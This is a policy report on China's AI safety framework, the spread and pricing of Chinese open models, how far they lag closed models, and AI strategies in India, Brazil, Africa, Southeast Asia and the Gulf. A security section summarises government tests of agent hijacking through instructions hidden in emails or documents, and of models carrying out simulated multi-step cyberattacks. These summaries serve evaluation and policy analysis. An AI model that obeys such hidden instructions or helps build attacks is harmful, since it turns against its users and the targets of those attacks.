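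The framework is advisory, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they assess companies, according to the law scholar Wen Yuheng in a state television interview, 央视新闻's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Companies are supposed to test themselves, outside bodies to verify the results and regulators to make spot checks, according to a second state television report, 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, an official of the internet regulator admits that some routine professional testing, including tests of models' safeguards, still has to be developed. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines saying that developers of AI agents should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. China's firmest rules therefore deal with content, labels and users' welfare, while most of what it has published on loss of control is guidance.

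The concern seems to go beyond the committee. President Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". But Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful and governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and few publicly favour slowing it down. When the American lab Anthropic called for a slower pace, the state-run Global Times attacked the idea as a Cold War tactic. TC260 calls innovation the first priority, although it also proposes research into shared guidelines for catastrophic risks. That gives foreign negotiators an opening to discuss testing and emergencies, but perhaps not yet limits on AI.

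### A doctrine for the rest of the world

China launched its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. China's main aims are to help poorer countries build AI capacity, share open-source technology, and make the United Nations the main forum for AI governance. The State Council repeated all three a month later in AI Plus, calling AI an "international public good" and the UN the "primary channel" for governing it.

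The Five-Year Plan sets out ways to put the doctrine into practice, including an AI platform for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative (China's programme of overseas infrastructure and trade) and a centre for cooperation on applications. It also encourages partner countries to work together on regulations, technical standards and ethical guidelines. This is closer to the American exports programme than the language of public goods suggests. Both governments expect countries that adopt their technology to adopt their rules as well, though China offers its partners a part in writing those rules.

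China has practical reasons to prefer the UN. Most members are developing countries that want access to AI more than limits on it, and the United States cannot count on a majority of them. The capacity building China offers also trains people on Chinese systems, though it can still be useful to a country that has few other offers. Because these reasons are practical, China's support for the UN may depend on what the UN decides.

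The safety framework of September 2026 already shows some flexibility on this point. Its principle on international cooperation calls for full use of "authoritative" and open platforms, and names only China's own, WAICO.

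## Why are China's leading models open, and who uses them?

China's government calls AI an international public good, but companies publish the models, and they did so before AI Plus made it national policy. The turning point came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. Baidu and Moonshot, which had kept their models mostly closed, then began to publish them between February and July 2025, according to *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* by Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open models.

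In July 2026, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Fortune (2026) called it the largest open language model available. It ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index, a little behind the best American models, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

### Why companies give models away

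One explanation is a shortage of chips. A company that sells access to a model needs compute for every request, and Chinese companies have little to spare. Three days after it unveiled K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A week later it published the weights, which let other companies run K3 on their own chips.

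Willison (2026) found seven companies already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Most charged the same as Moonshot. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must first make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot can therefore earn money from K3 even when the model runs on chips Moonshot doesn't own.

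The shortage can't be the whole explanation. Moonshot had published earlier Kimi models before it ran out of capacity to serve customers. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models, would need few chips to serve many of its most downloaded models itself, because they are small enough to run on a laptop.

Alibaba has more to gain from developers abroad. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes a cycle in which developers adopt Qwen and build new versions of it, which attract more developers. Alibaba also sells Qwen through its cloud service to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa, so the free models can bring in paying customers. Openness also helps with trust, because a foreign company that would never send its data to a Chinese server can run the model on its own servers.

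Over 80% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters have permissive licences that allow commercial use, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). Giving models away doesn't seem to ruin sales. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million after it released the open model K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026).

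Competition at home probably pushed the more reluctant companies to open their models. Once DeepSeek was giving away a strong model, its rivals would have had trouble charging for a closed one that was no better. The timing of Baidu's and Moonshot's change fits this explanation but is only circumstantial evidence.

American politicians tend to stress the Chinese state's role. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on China, calls open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. It notes that the State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds and subsidised compute help the labs bear heavy losses. It also quotes researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

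This is good evidence that the Chinese government wants open models to spread and helps to pay for them. It is weaker evidence that officials made the companies release their models openly. The companies shifted to open models in early 2025, months before AI Plus, and Lim and Wen write that the fit between open models and Xi's diplomacy is not necessarily by design. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises Congress on China, says that chip controls and sustained state support both favoured open development.

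The researchers' own beliefs are the hardest motive to test. Moonshot says it published K3 to spread advanced AI and promote research on AGI, but a company with purely commercial motives would probably say the same. A better test is what a lab does when openness becomes risky. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said in August 2026 that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. It then published the weights. Z.ai is evidently committed to openness, but it is hard to say whether this is out of principle or for business reasons.

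Commercial motives are the main reason China's leading models are open, and the state has strengthened those motives. The openness may not last, because a lab with plenty of chips and loyal customers would have less reason to publish its best model, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models.

### Counting the users

Nobody knows how many people use Chinese open models, because companies don't have to tell anyone when they download one. Researchers usually count downloads from Hugging Face instead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, counting one per user per day and leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Among models created in the final year, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. Most of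 the other downloads were of models published by individuals and international online groups, many of whom adapt other people's models.

Newer counts show a much bigger lead for China. Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It found that Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025 and had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. The report leaves out image generators and most adapted versions, which is probably one reason it found a wider gap than Longpre and colleagues did.

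Company figures need more caution. Alibaba told reporters in August that people had downloaded its models more than 3 billion times in six months, or about 500 million a month. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February. Alibaba may also be counting downloads from other websites and of other kinds of model.

Download counts can overstate use because machines do much of the downloading. Suppose a programmer's automatic test fetches a small model 20 times a day. Lambert and Brand would count 600 downloads a month, and Longpre and colleagues about 30, even if no one has asked the model a question. This inflates the counts for small models most. According to a summary of Hugging Face's summer report in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* (2026), models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads of models whose size is known, and those with over 100 billion for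 1%.

Download counts can also understate use. A bank that downloads K3 once and uses it to answer a million customers counts as one download. The counts also leave out people who use K3 through a cloud service or download it from ModelScope, a rival website.

Token counts from paid services come closer to measuring actual work. Tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of tokens among the leading open models on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that by mid-2026 the six most popular models on the site, open or closed, were Chinese, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh.

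But Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter's data unreliable, because the platform has a limited group of users and attracts people who want models they can't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic's big customers, for example, can buy directly from Anthropic. Vercel, a platform for web developers, may be more typical. Open models from all countries handled nearly a third of its AI requests in June 2026, 龙 reports.

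American companies also use Chinese open models. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, which helped prompt the congressional investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The investigators concluded that Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track because companies adapt and rename the models.

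In Africa, Munga finds many developers turning to Chinese open models, but warns against seeing this as choosing China. Her example is Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model. Its developer built it on Qwen 3, then used Google's open model Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train, needed less compute to run, fitted on phones and could handle speech, which is important where many people can't read. A developer who can switch this easily doesn't depend much on China, and downloads of Chinese models in Uganda are weak evidence of political loyalty.

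### What a small firm would pay

Suppose a small firm uses a model to draft 1,000 customer replies a day, each about 500 words. That comes to roughly 20 million output tokens a month. The table shows what this would cost.

| Model | Type | Price per million output tokens | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed, small | $5 | $100 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | $300 |
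| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25 | $500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed, top tier | $50 | $1,000 |

凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) gives the prices for GLM-5.2 and Fable 5, which date from 1 December. The other prices date from mid-2026. The table excludes what the firm would pay for the text it sends to the model.

GLM-5.2 saves a lot of money only for firms that would otherwise buy an expensive closed model. It costs less than a tenth as much as Fable 5 and did better on one test of web page design. But drafting customer replies probably doesn't require a top-tier model, and the cheapest closed model costs only $12 a month more than GLM-5.2.

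Price per token can also mislead, because some models use more tokens than others to do the same job. In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, for example, DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on cost too, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

All these prices are for models that run on someone else's computers. If the firm wanted to keep its customers' data in the building, it would need a powerful server of its own. At an assumed rent of $20 an hour, the server would cost $14,400 a month, however little the firm used it. This would be cheaper than buying GLM-5.2 from a host only if the firm produced over 3 billion tokens a month, more than 160 times what it needs. Smaller open models need much cheaper machines, which helps to explain why they are so popular.

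### How far behind are they?

To measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones, researchers find when a closed model first scored as well. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber skills, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

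Estimates of the lag range from two to ten months, mainly because they use different tests. Hugging Face's autumn report puts it at two to five months. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates two to three and a half months, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's average is four months, which it describes as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

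Open models lag further behind on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. It scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on a well-known public test of software engineering, but 42% to 78% on a private test that CAISI wrote.

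One possible reason is that labs prepare their models for the public tests. Another is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a better one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results on the hardest hacking tasks. The House committees say federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fake accounts to collect outputs from American models. Either way, the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

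China's lag behind the United States is slightly different from the lag of open models behind closed ones. Epoch AI's seven-month average for Chinese models goes back to 2023, so it includes periods when the gap was much wider. The two lags are now nearly the same because the best open models are mostly Chinese.

The gap between open and closed models has narrowed in hacking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. This matters even if American models stay ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its model Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. By September, according to the House committees, an American lab reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, could build complete cyberattack tools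 about as well as Mythos Preview.

### Security and censorship

CAISI has tested several Chinese models, with mixed results. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack that tries to hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or document. Against hijacking attacks that CAISI designed itself, it held up better than other open models but not as well as the American closed models. It refused most of the openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of the ten tasks that involved building an actual attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

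Kimi K3 didn't refuse such work either. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. No one was defending the network, so a real company would be harder to break into.

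Criminals already use such models. The attacker behind a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House committees.

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An Egyptian student using it in Arabic might hardly notice the censorship, while a Malaysian using it in Chinese would. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not cover censorship, so it doesn't show whether newer models follow the same pattern.

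These comparisons call for caution because, in the safeguard tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models as the public gets them, with extra filters that screen for dangerous requests. Z.ai may have filters on its own service too, and CAISI acknowledges that testing the service might have given different results. CAISI's approach suits a buyer who plans to download the model, since the weights come without outside filters, but it is less fair to Z.ai as a provider.

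The two institutes tested hacking ability with the American models' filters switched off, to see the most the models could do. The results therefore exaggerate the American lead in what an ordinary user can get. The institutes also based K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

In an independent audit of K3, Anzen Research found that some measures of bad behaviour changed several-fold between two set-ups, and that some refusals came from the company hosting the model rather than from K3. A single test is therefore weak evidence of how K3 will behave in other set-ups.

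Some critics want more testing. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stalled inside the government. The official also complains that Chinese developers publish much less about safety than American ones. Joint tests with the British institute should ease doubts about CAISI's neutrality, especially when the two institutes publish their methods.

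### American and European open models

The United States used to lead in open models, mainly because of Meta's Llama. Llama was still the most downloaded Western model family at the end of 2025, even though Meta had stopped updating it, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. In the first seven months of 2026, Nvidia and AMD published the most new models of any American companies, 华尔街见闻 reports. Both make chips and adapt the models to run well on them, so the free models also help promote their hardware.

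Most American open models with over 100 billion parameters were adapted from Chinese ones. In five of those seven months, the biggest original American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the biggest Chinese one always had at least 754 billion. The main American exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The adapted models could be awkward for the American exports programme, which forbids Chinese models. A company that includes an American open model in its package would have to check that it isn't based on a Chinese one.

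There is demand for American open models. Lambert and Brand compared large models with others of similar size and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the expected downloads. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had fewer than expected. CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* recommends that Washington support open models more strongly, adjust its export controls and encourage permissive licences.

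Amazon released its open model Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat Ergo on two coding tests. So Ergo competes well on price with American closed models, but it gives developers who are happy with Kimi little reason to switch yet.

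Europe's main open model is Large 4, a trillion-parameter model from the Paris company Mistral. The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reported its release in late October. Large 4 gives governments a large open model that is neither American nor Chinese, but Europe is far behind. Its share of new models built on other open models fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand.

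If Ergo and Large 4 succeed, Western governments will have less reason to worry about dependence on China. The risk of misuse will remain, since users can remove the safeguards from American and French models too. Any international limit on AI capabilities would have to deal with open models from all three countries.

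## What do governments in the Global South want from AI?

Most governments in the Global South care more about using AI than about building the most powerful systems. They ask for affordable access, trained people, jobs, AI that works in their own languages and a say in the rules. A few, mainly India and the Gulf states, also hope to sell AI to other countries in the Global South. Nearly all Global South countries are starting with very little of the AI stack.

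### What is missing

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines how much compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. It uses data on where nine large cloud providers, which together have about 70% of the world market, offer AI chips to customers.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 132 such sites in 33 countries. Nine of those countries had only hardware for running finished models, not for training new ones. Brazil was the only country in South America with a site, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

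Ownership is even more concentrated. American companies run 87 of the sites, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Only 26 sites are in the United States, so American companies must run at least 61 in other countries. A government can therefore host a large AI data centre but have little say over it.

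The survey leaves out private clusters and smaller local providers, so it misses some of what developing countries have. But newer figures are no more encouraging. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people and 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of the region's data centres are ready for AI, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*.

Counts of data centres give a more favourable picture of Africa's capacity, but they are too unreliable to use. *Africa's data center growth needs power sector overhaul* (Akwagyiram, 2026) reports about 160 data centres in Africa, or 5.5% of the global total, which implies about 2,900 worldwide. But Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States alone, so the two sources must define "data centre" differently. Neither count measures how much computing the data centres can do.

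The gap in AI use is smaller than the gap in hardware. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The table combines its figures from *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
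|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the Global North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio has hardly changed. In the second quarter, use grew at a slightly faster rate in the South. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), the estimates come from data that the company's own products collect, adjusted for other devices and for internet access. They are probably least accurate in countries where most people go online by phone.

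Differences in AI use within the Global South are far larger than the average gap. In the United Arab Emirates, 73.3% of working-age people use generative AI, the highest rate in the world, according to البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). Middle-income countries produced over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025 and low-income countries less than 1%, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), which lists Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam among the top users.

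In the poorest countries, a lack of electricity and internet access is a more basic obstacle to using AI than a lack of chips, and free models don't remove it. Worldwide, 2.2 billion people are offline, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), and some 900 million of them live in Sub-Saharan Africa. Nearly a third of rural schools in that region lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026).

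Language is another obstacle. Models learn a language from text, but languages spoken mainly in poorer countries have far too little of it online, while nearly half of all web addresses are in English, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A model trained on little Chichewa text makes more mistakes in Chichewa. Using it in Chichewa also tends to cost more, because software designed around English text splits Chichewa words into more tokens, and customers pay by the token.

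Poor support for local languages seems to reduce the number of people who use AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little training data, even after adjusting for income and internet access. The problem can be fixed, at least for languages with enough text. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia, including Thailand, to models' better command of Asian languages.

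The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends that developing countries first adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them to local needs, and only later try to advance the technology. It calls frontier models an unrealistic goal for most of these countries in the near future. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) reports that over 60 countries have a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed theirs with dedicated public money for compute.

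### India

India is trying to do all three at once. Its cabinet approved the five-year IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) puts the mission's budget at $1.2 billion. Over two-fifths of the money is for compute.

Private data-centre companies buy most of the chips and bid to supply them, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost when start-ups, researchers and public bodies use them. By the end of 2025 the companies had offered about 38,000 chips, at an average price well under a dollar an hour. This arrangement suits a country with limited money, because the suppliers bear most of the loss when the chips go out of date.

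The national pool of chips is still small by frontier standards. Even if every chip were as powerful as an H100, it would have about a fortieth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Foreign companies are also building far more than the state is. Microsoft alone plans to invest $17.5 billion in Indian data centres by 2029, more than 14 times the mission's budget.

The mission also supports Indian models. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a "sovereign" language model on subsidised chips. Sarvam's next release, in May 2025, was adapted from an open Mistral model, and Indian critics questioned whether it was sovereign. In February 2026 Sarvam introduced two models it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters. The best Chinese open models are many times that size, but a model for Indian languages can be useful without matching them.

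India has so far chosen not to pass a general AI law. The technology ministry's November 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and put innovation ahead of restraint. Deepfakes are an exception. Since February 2026, platforms have had to label AI-generated content and take down unlawful material within three hours of an official order.

AI adoption is weak among ordinary Indian businesses. The World Bank reports that only 23% of India's formal firms say they use AI, compared with 43% of American firms, and that India is even further behind in advanced uses. It attributes this to unreliable electricity, slow broadband and gaps in adult literacy, which subsidised chips will not fix.

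### Brazil

Brazil has a larger plan than India and wants stricter rules. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government presented the Brazilian AI Plan in July 2024, with 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) to spend by 2028. More than half is for business innovation, and the rest is for areas such as infrastructure, training and public services. The government also promised one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. The first step, an upgrade of the existing national machine, Santos Dumont, fell well short of that goal.

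Private money matters more than public money in Brazil too. Aykut and colleagues report that Chinese companies announced about $41 billion of data-centre projects there in 2025, ten times the amount in the government's plan, but warn that companies may delay or drop such projects. Data centres also cause local conflicts. In the north-eastern state of Ceará, Anacé Indigenous people have protested against a data centre for TikTok because of its effects on their land and water.

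Brazil gets most of its electricity from dams, so water shortages can also affect its power supply. Aykut and colleagues point out that countries with hydropower burn more coal and gas when reservoirs are low. In a dry year, a data centre that buys "clean" Brazilian power could therefore increase the use of these fuels.

Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, would sort systems by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does. It would forbid some uses, put duties on the makers of high-risk systems, and let people demand an explanation of decisions that affect them. It would also make AI companies pay for copyrighted Brazilian work in their training data. This provision appeals to a country whose writers and musicians supply data to foreign labs without getting anything in return.

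Brazil's Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies did not vote on it in 2025. Technology companies oppose the copyright rules, and some legislators worry that strict duties would drive investment elsewhere. Brazil wants to attract big foreign companies and also regulate them, and it is hard to do both quickly.

### The African Union, Kenya and Nigeria

In its Continental AI Strategy, adopted in July 2024, the African Union asks member states to build skills, data sets and shared computing, and to adopt compatible national policies. The strategy isn't binding, and the African Union has little money of its own to fund it. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed an Africa AI Fund with a target of $60 billion in public, private and charitable money, but nobody had pledged most of that amount.

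African leaders take AI seriously and see it mainly as an economic opportunity. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) reports that AI was at the centre of the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi in May 2026. According to iAfrica, the UN Economic Commission for Africa hopes that AI and data analysis will raise productivity on a continent whose growth has come mostly from adding workers and capital.

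Kenya published a national strategy in March 2025 that concentrates on infrastructure, data and research. The country's best-known AI project is a data centre that Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced in 2024. They planned to invest $1 billion and run the site on geothermal power. The experience of Kenyan workers also shows why governments care about the quality of AI jobs as well as the number. Some helped make ChatGPT safer by labelling violent and abusive text, in some cases for less than $2 an hour, and others have sued Meta over similar work.

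Nigeria has put more emphasis on language. In September 2025 its government released N-ATLaS, an open model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. The developers adapted a small version of Meta's Llama, which is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. This is close to what the World Bank means by "adapt". The approach also leaves Nigeria dependent on foreign companies for the next good model to adapt.

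Electricity limits all these plans. A data-centre executive told Akwagyiram that African governments must open their power markets if they want private investors to supply the electricity AI needs. Nigeria and South Africa have each attracted more than $5 billion in foreign data-centre projects since 2020, Aykut and colleagues find, while much of the continent has had few or none. This uneven investment is an argument for sharing data centres across borders, although each government would then have to let some of its data leave the country.

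### Vietnam and Indonesia

Vietnam's 2021 strategy aims to put the country among the top four in Southeast Asia for AI by 2030. In December 2024, the Communist Party's Politburo told the government to spend at least 3% of the annual budget on science, technology and digital services. A year later, Vietnam passed the first general AI law in Southeast Asia, which has been in force since March 2026. The law regulates AI systems by level of risk and sets up a national fund for AI development, so it is partly an industrial policy.

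Vietnam's government now wants Vietnamese companies to design chips as well as package them, because the country's part in the AI supply chain consists mostly of foreign-owned factories. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country hosts and which ones its companies hold. Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing, but Vietnamese companies hold only one. Switzerland hosts one, while Swiss companies hold nine. The foreign factories give Vietnam jobs and experience, but owners in Seoul or California decide whether they expand or leave.

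Indonesia has relied more on partnerships. Indosat, a telecoms company, has announced an AI cloud with Nvidia, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run or plan cloud services in the country, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Indosat and the technology company GoTo also adapted American open models for Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese, and released them as Sahabat-AI. A government white paper in August 2025 proposed a sovereign AI fund but did not specify its size.

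Indonesia's plans could still fail because many exports of advanced American chips to the country now need a US government licence. At home, the main problem is energy. Aykut and colleagues cite a forecast that emissions from data centres in Indonesia and Malaysia will grow several times over by 2030, despite both countries' promises on clean energy.

### The Gulf states

The Gulf states have the capital and energy that other developing countries lack. The World Bank reports that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both rank in the world's top 25 for AI development and computing capacity. The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and have an AI strategy that runs to 2031. In 2025, Saudi Arabia set up Humain, a state-backed company intended to cover the whole AI stack.

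The budgets of both plans are hard to estimate because much of the money goes through sovereign wealth funds and state-backed companies, but the projects are large. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that is planned to reach five gigawatts, the output of about five large nuclear reactors. OpenAI and its partners are to use one gigawatt of it.

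The Emirates also produce their own models. Falcon and Jais are the best known, and Jais specialises in Arabic. K2 Think, a reasoning model that a university in Abu Dhabi released in 2025, builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The Emirates, a close American partner that depends on Nvidia chips, therefore have a flagship model with a Chinese base.

Cheap energy alone would not have got the Gulf this far. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in computing among 85 countries. Chips make up most of the cost and have a world price, so the cost of producing compute differs between countries by only 12% to 20%. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $1 in an ordinary country and 85 cents in one with very cheap power. A foreign bank that wants a 15-cent discount to accept weak data laws, or the risk that the government breaks a power contract, has no reason to move its work there.

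Lokshin concludes that a country that wants to export needs stable rules, finance and good political relations with its buyers more than it needs cheap electricity. The Gulf states can pay for much of this and have worked to build good relations with Washington. An energy-rich African country that built power plants without meeting these other conditions would probably export less than it hoped.

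Security is the Gulf's weakness. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the war in Iran, could disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it would probably not stop data-centre construction worldwide. Customers elsewhere may also hesitate to rely on computers so close to a conflict.

The Emirates now offer AI to poorer countries, and in November 2025 they announced $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. But of the about $75 billion in foreign data-centre projects that Emirati companies announced between 2016 and September 2025, $68 billion was for Western Europe and North America and only $2 billion for Africa, according to figures from Aykut and colleagues.

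### Where their interests meet and where they part

All these governments want AI that their people and businesses can afford, and the skills to adapt it. All have backed or encouraged models in local languages. They also object to rules that a few rich countries write without them, which is one reason India was keen to host the 2026 AI summit. Their strategies promise jobs too, although governments know more about how to train programmers than how many their economies will need.

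Governments in the Global South differ most over what kind of market they want. A government that only buys AI benefits from low prices, several competing suppliers and technical standards that make it easy to switch. A government that sells AI wants to keep its customers. India has experience as a supplier from digital identity, where an Indian institute created MOSIP, free software for national identity systems that the Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have used. If India offers AI on similarly open terms, its interests will stay close to its customers'. The Gulf states have invested in large data centres and will need customers to rent capacity in them.

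Limits on compute would also divide governments in the Global South. Kenya would lose little directly from a ceiling on frontier training. But Abu Dhabi is building a campus for the companies that a ceiling would restrict, and India wants to be able to build larger models of its own. States outside the United States and China may therefore oppose a cap even if they have no frontier lab.

These governments also regulate AI differently from one another. Vietnam has an AI law, Brazil has spent years on a bill, and India prefers guidelines. The World Bank's advice is closest to India's approach. It recommends starting with voluntary industry standards and using existing laws where those standards fail.

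### Which risks come first

Official strategies are the best evidence of how governments rank AI's risks, although governments write them partly to impress donors and investors. The risk that gets the most attention is missing out on AI's benefits. India's technology minister ties safety to inclusion and fair access to compute. The African Union's strategy is mostly about development. The World Bank warns that reliance on a few foreign companies creates "dependency risks".

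The next concern is harm that people already see, including fraud, deepfakes, biased decisions and loss of privacy. The African Union also cites threats to African cultures and indigenous knowledge. An AI system trained on European farming data can give a Kenyan farmer bad advice, and one that makes biased welfare decisions can do great harm where people have few ways to appeal.

Generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries, according to the World Bank. Yet many African governments fear that unemployment will grow, Akwagyiram writes, with the labour force set to almost double by 2050. The average risk is lower in poorer countries because AI will replace few farmers or market traders, but it does well at the office and call-centre work that governments hoped would employ young people. The Philippines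 is more exposed than the average for its region because it has a huge outsourcing industry.

Catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI, rank lower. Opinion surveys give only weak support to the idea that these risks mainly worry rich countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of respondents in the United States, Italy and Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16% in South Korea, which is rich. The question was about AI in daily life, so the results show that general unease doesn't follow income, but they don't measure concern about catastrophe.

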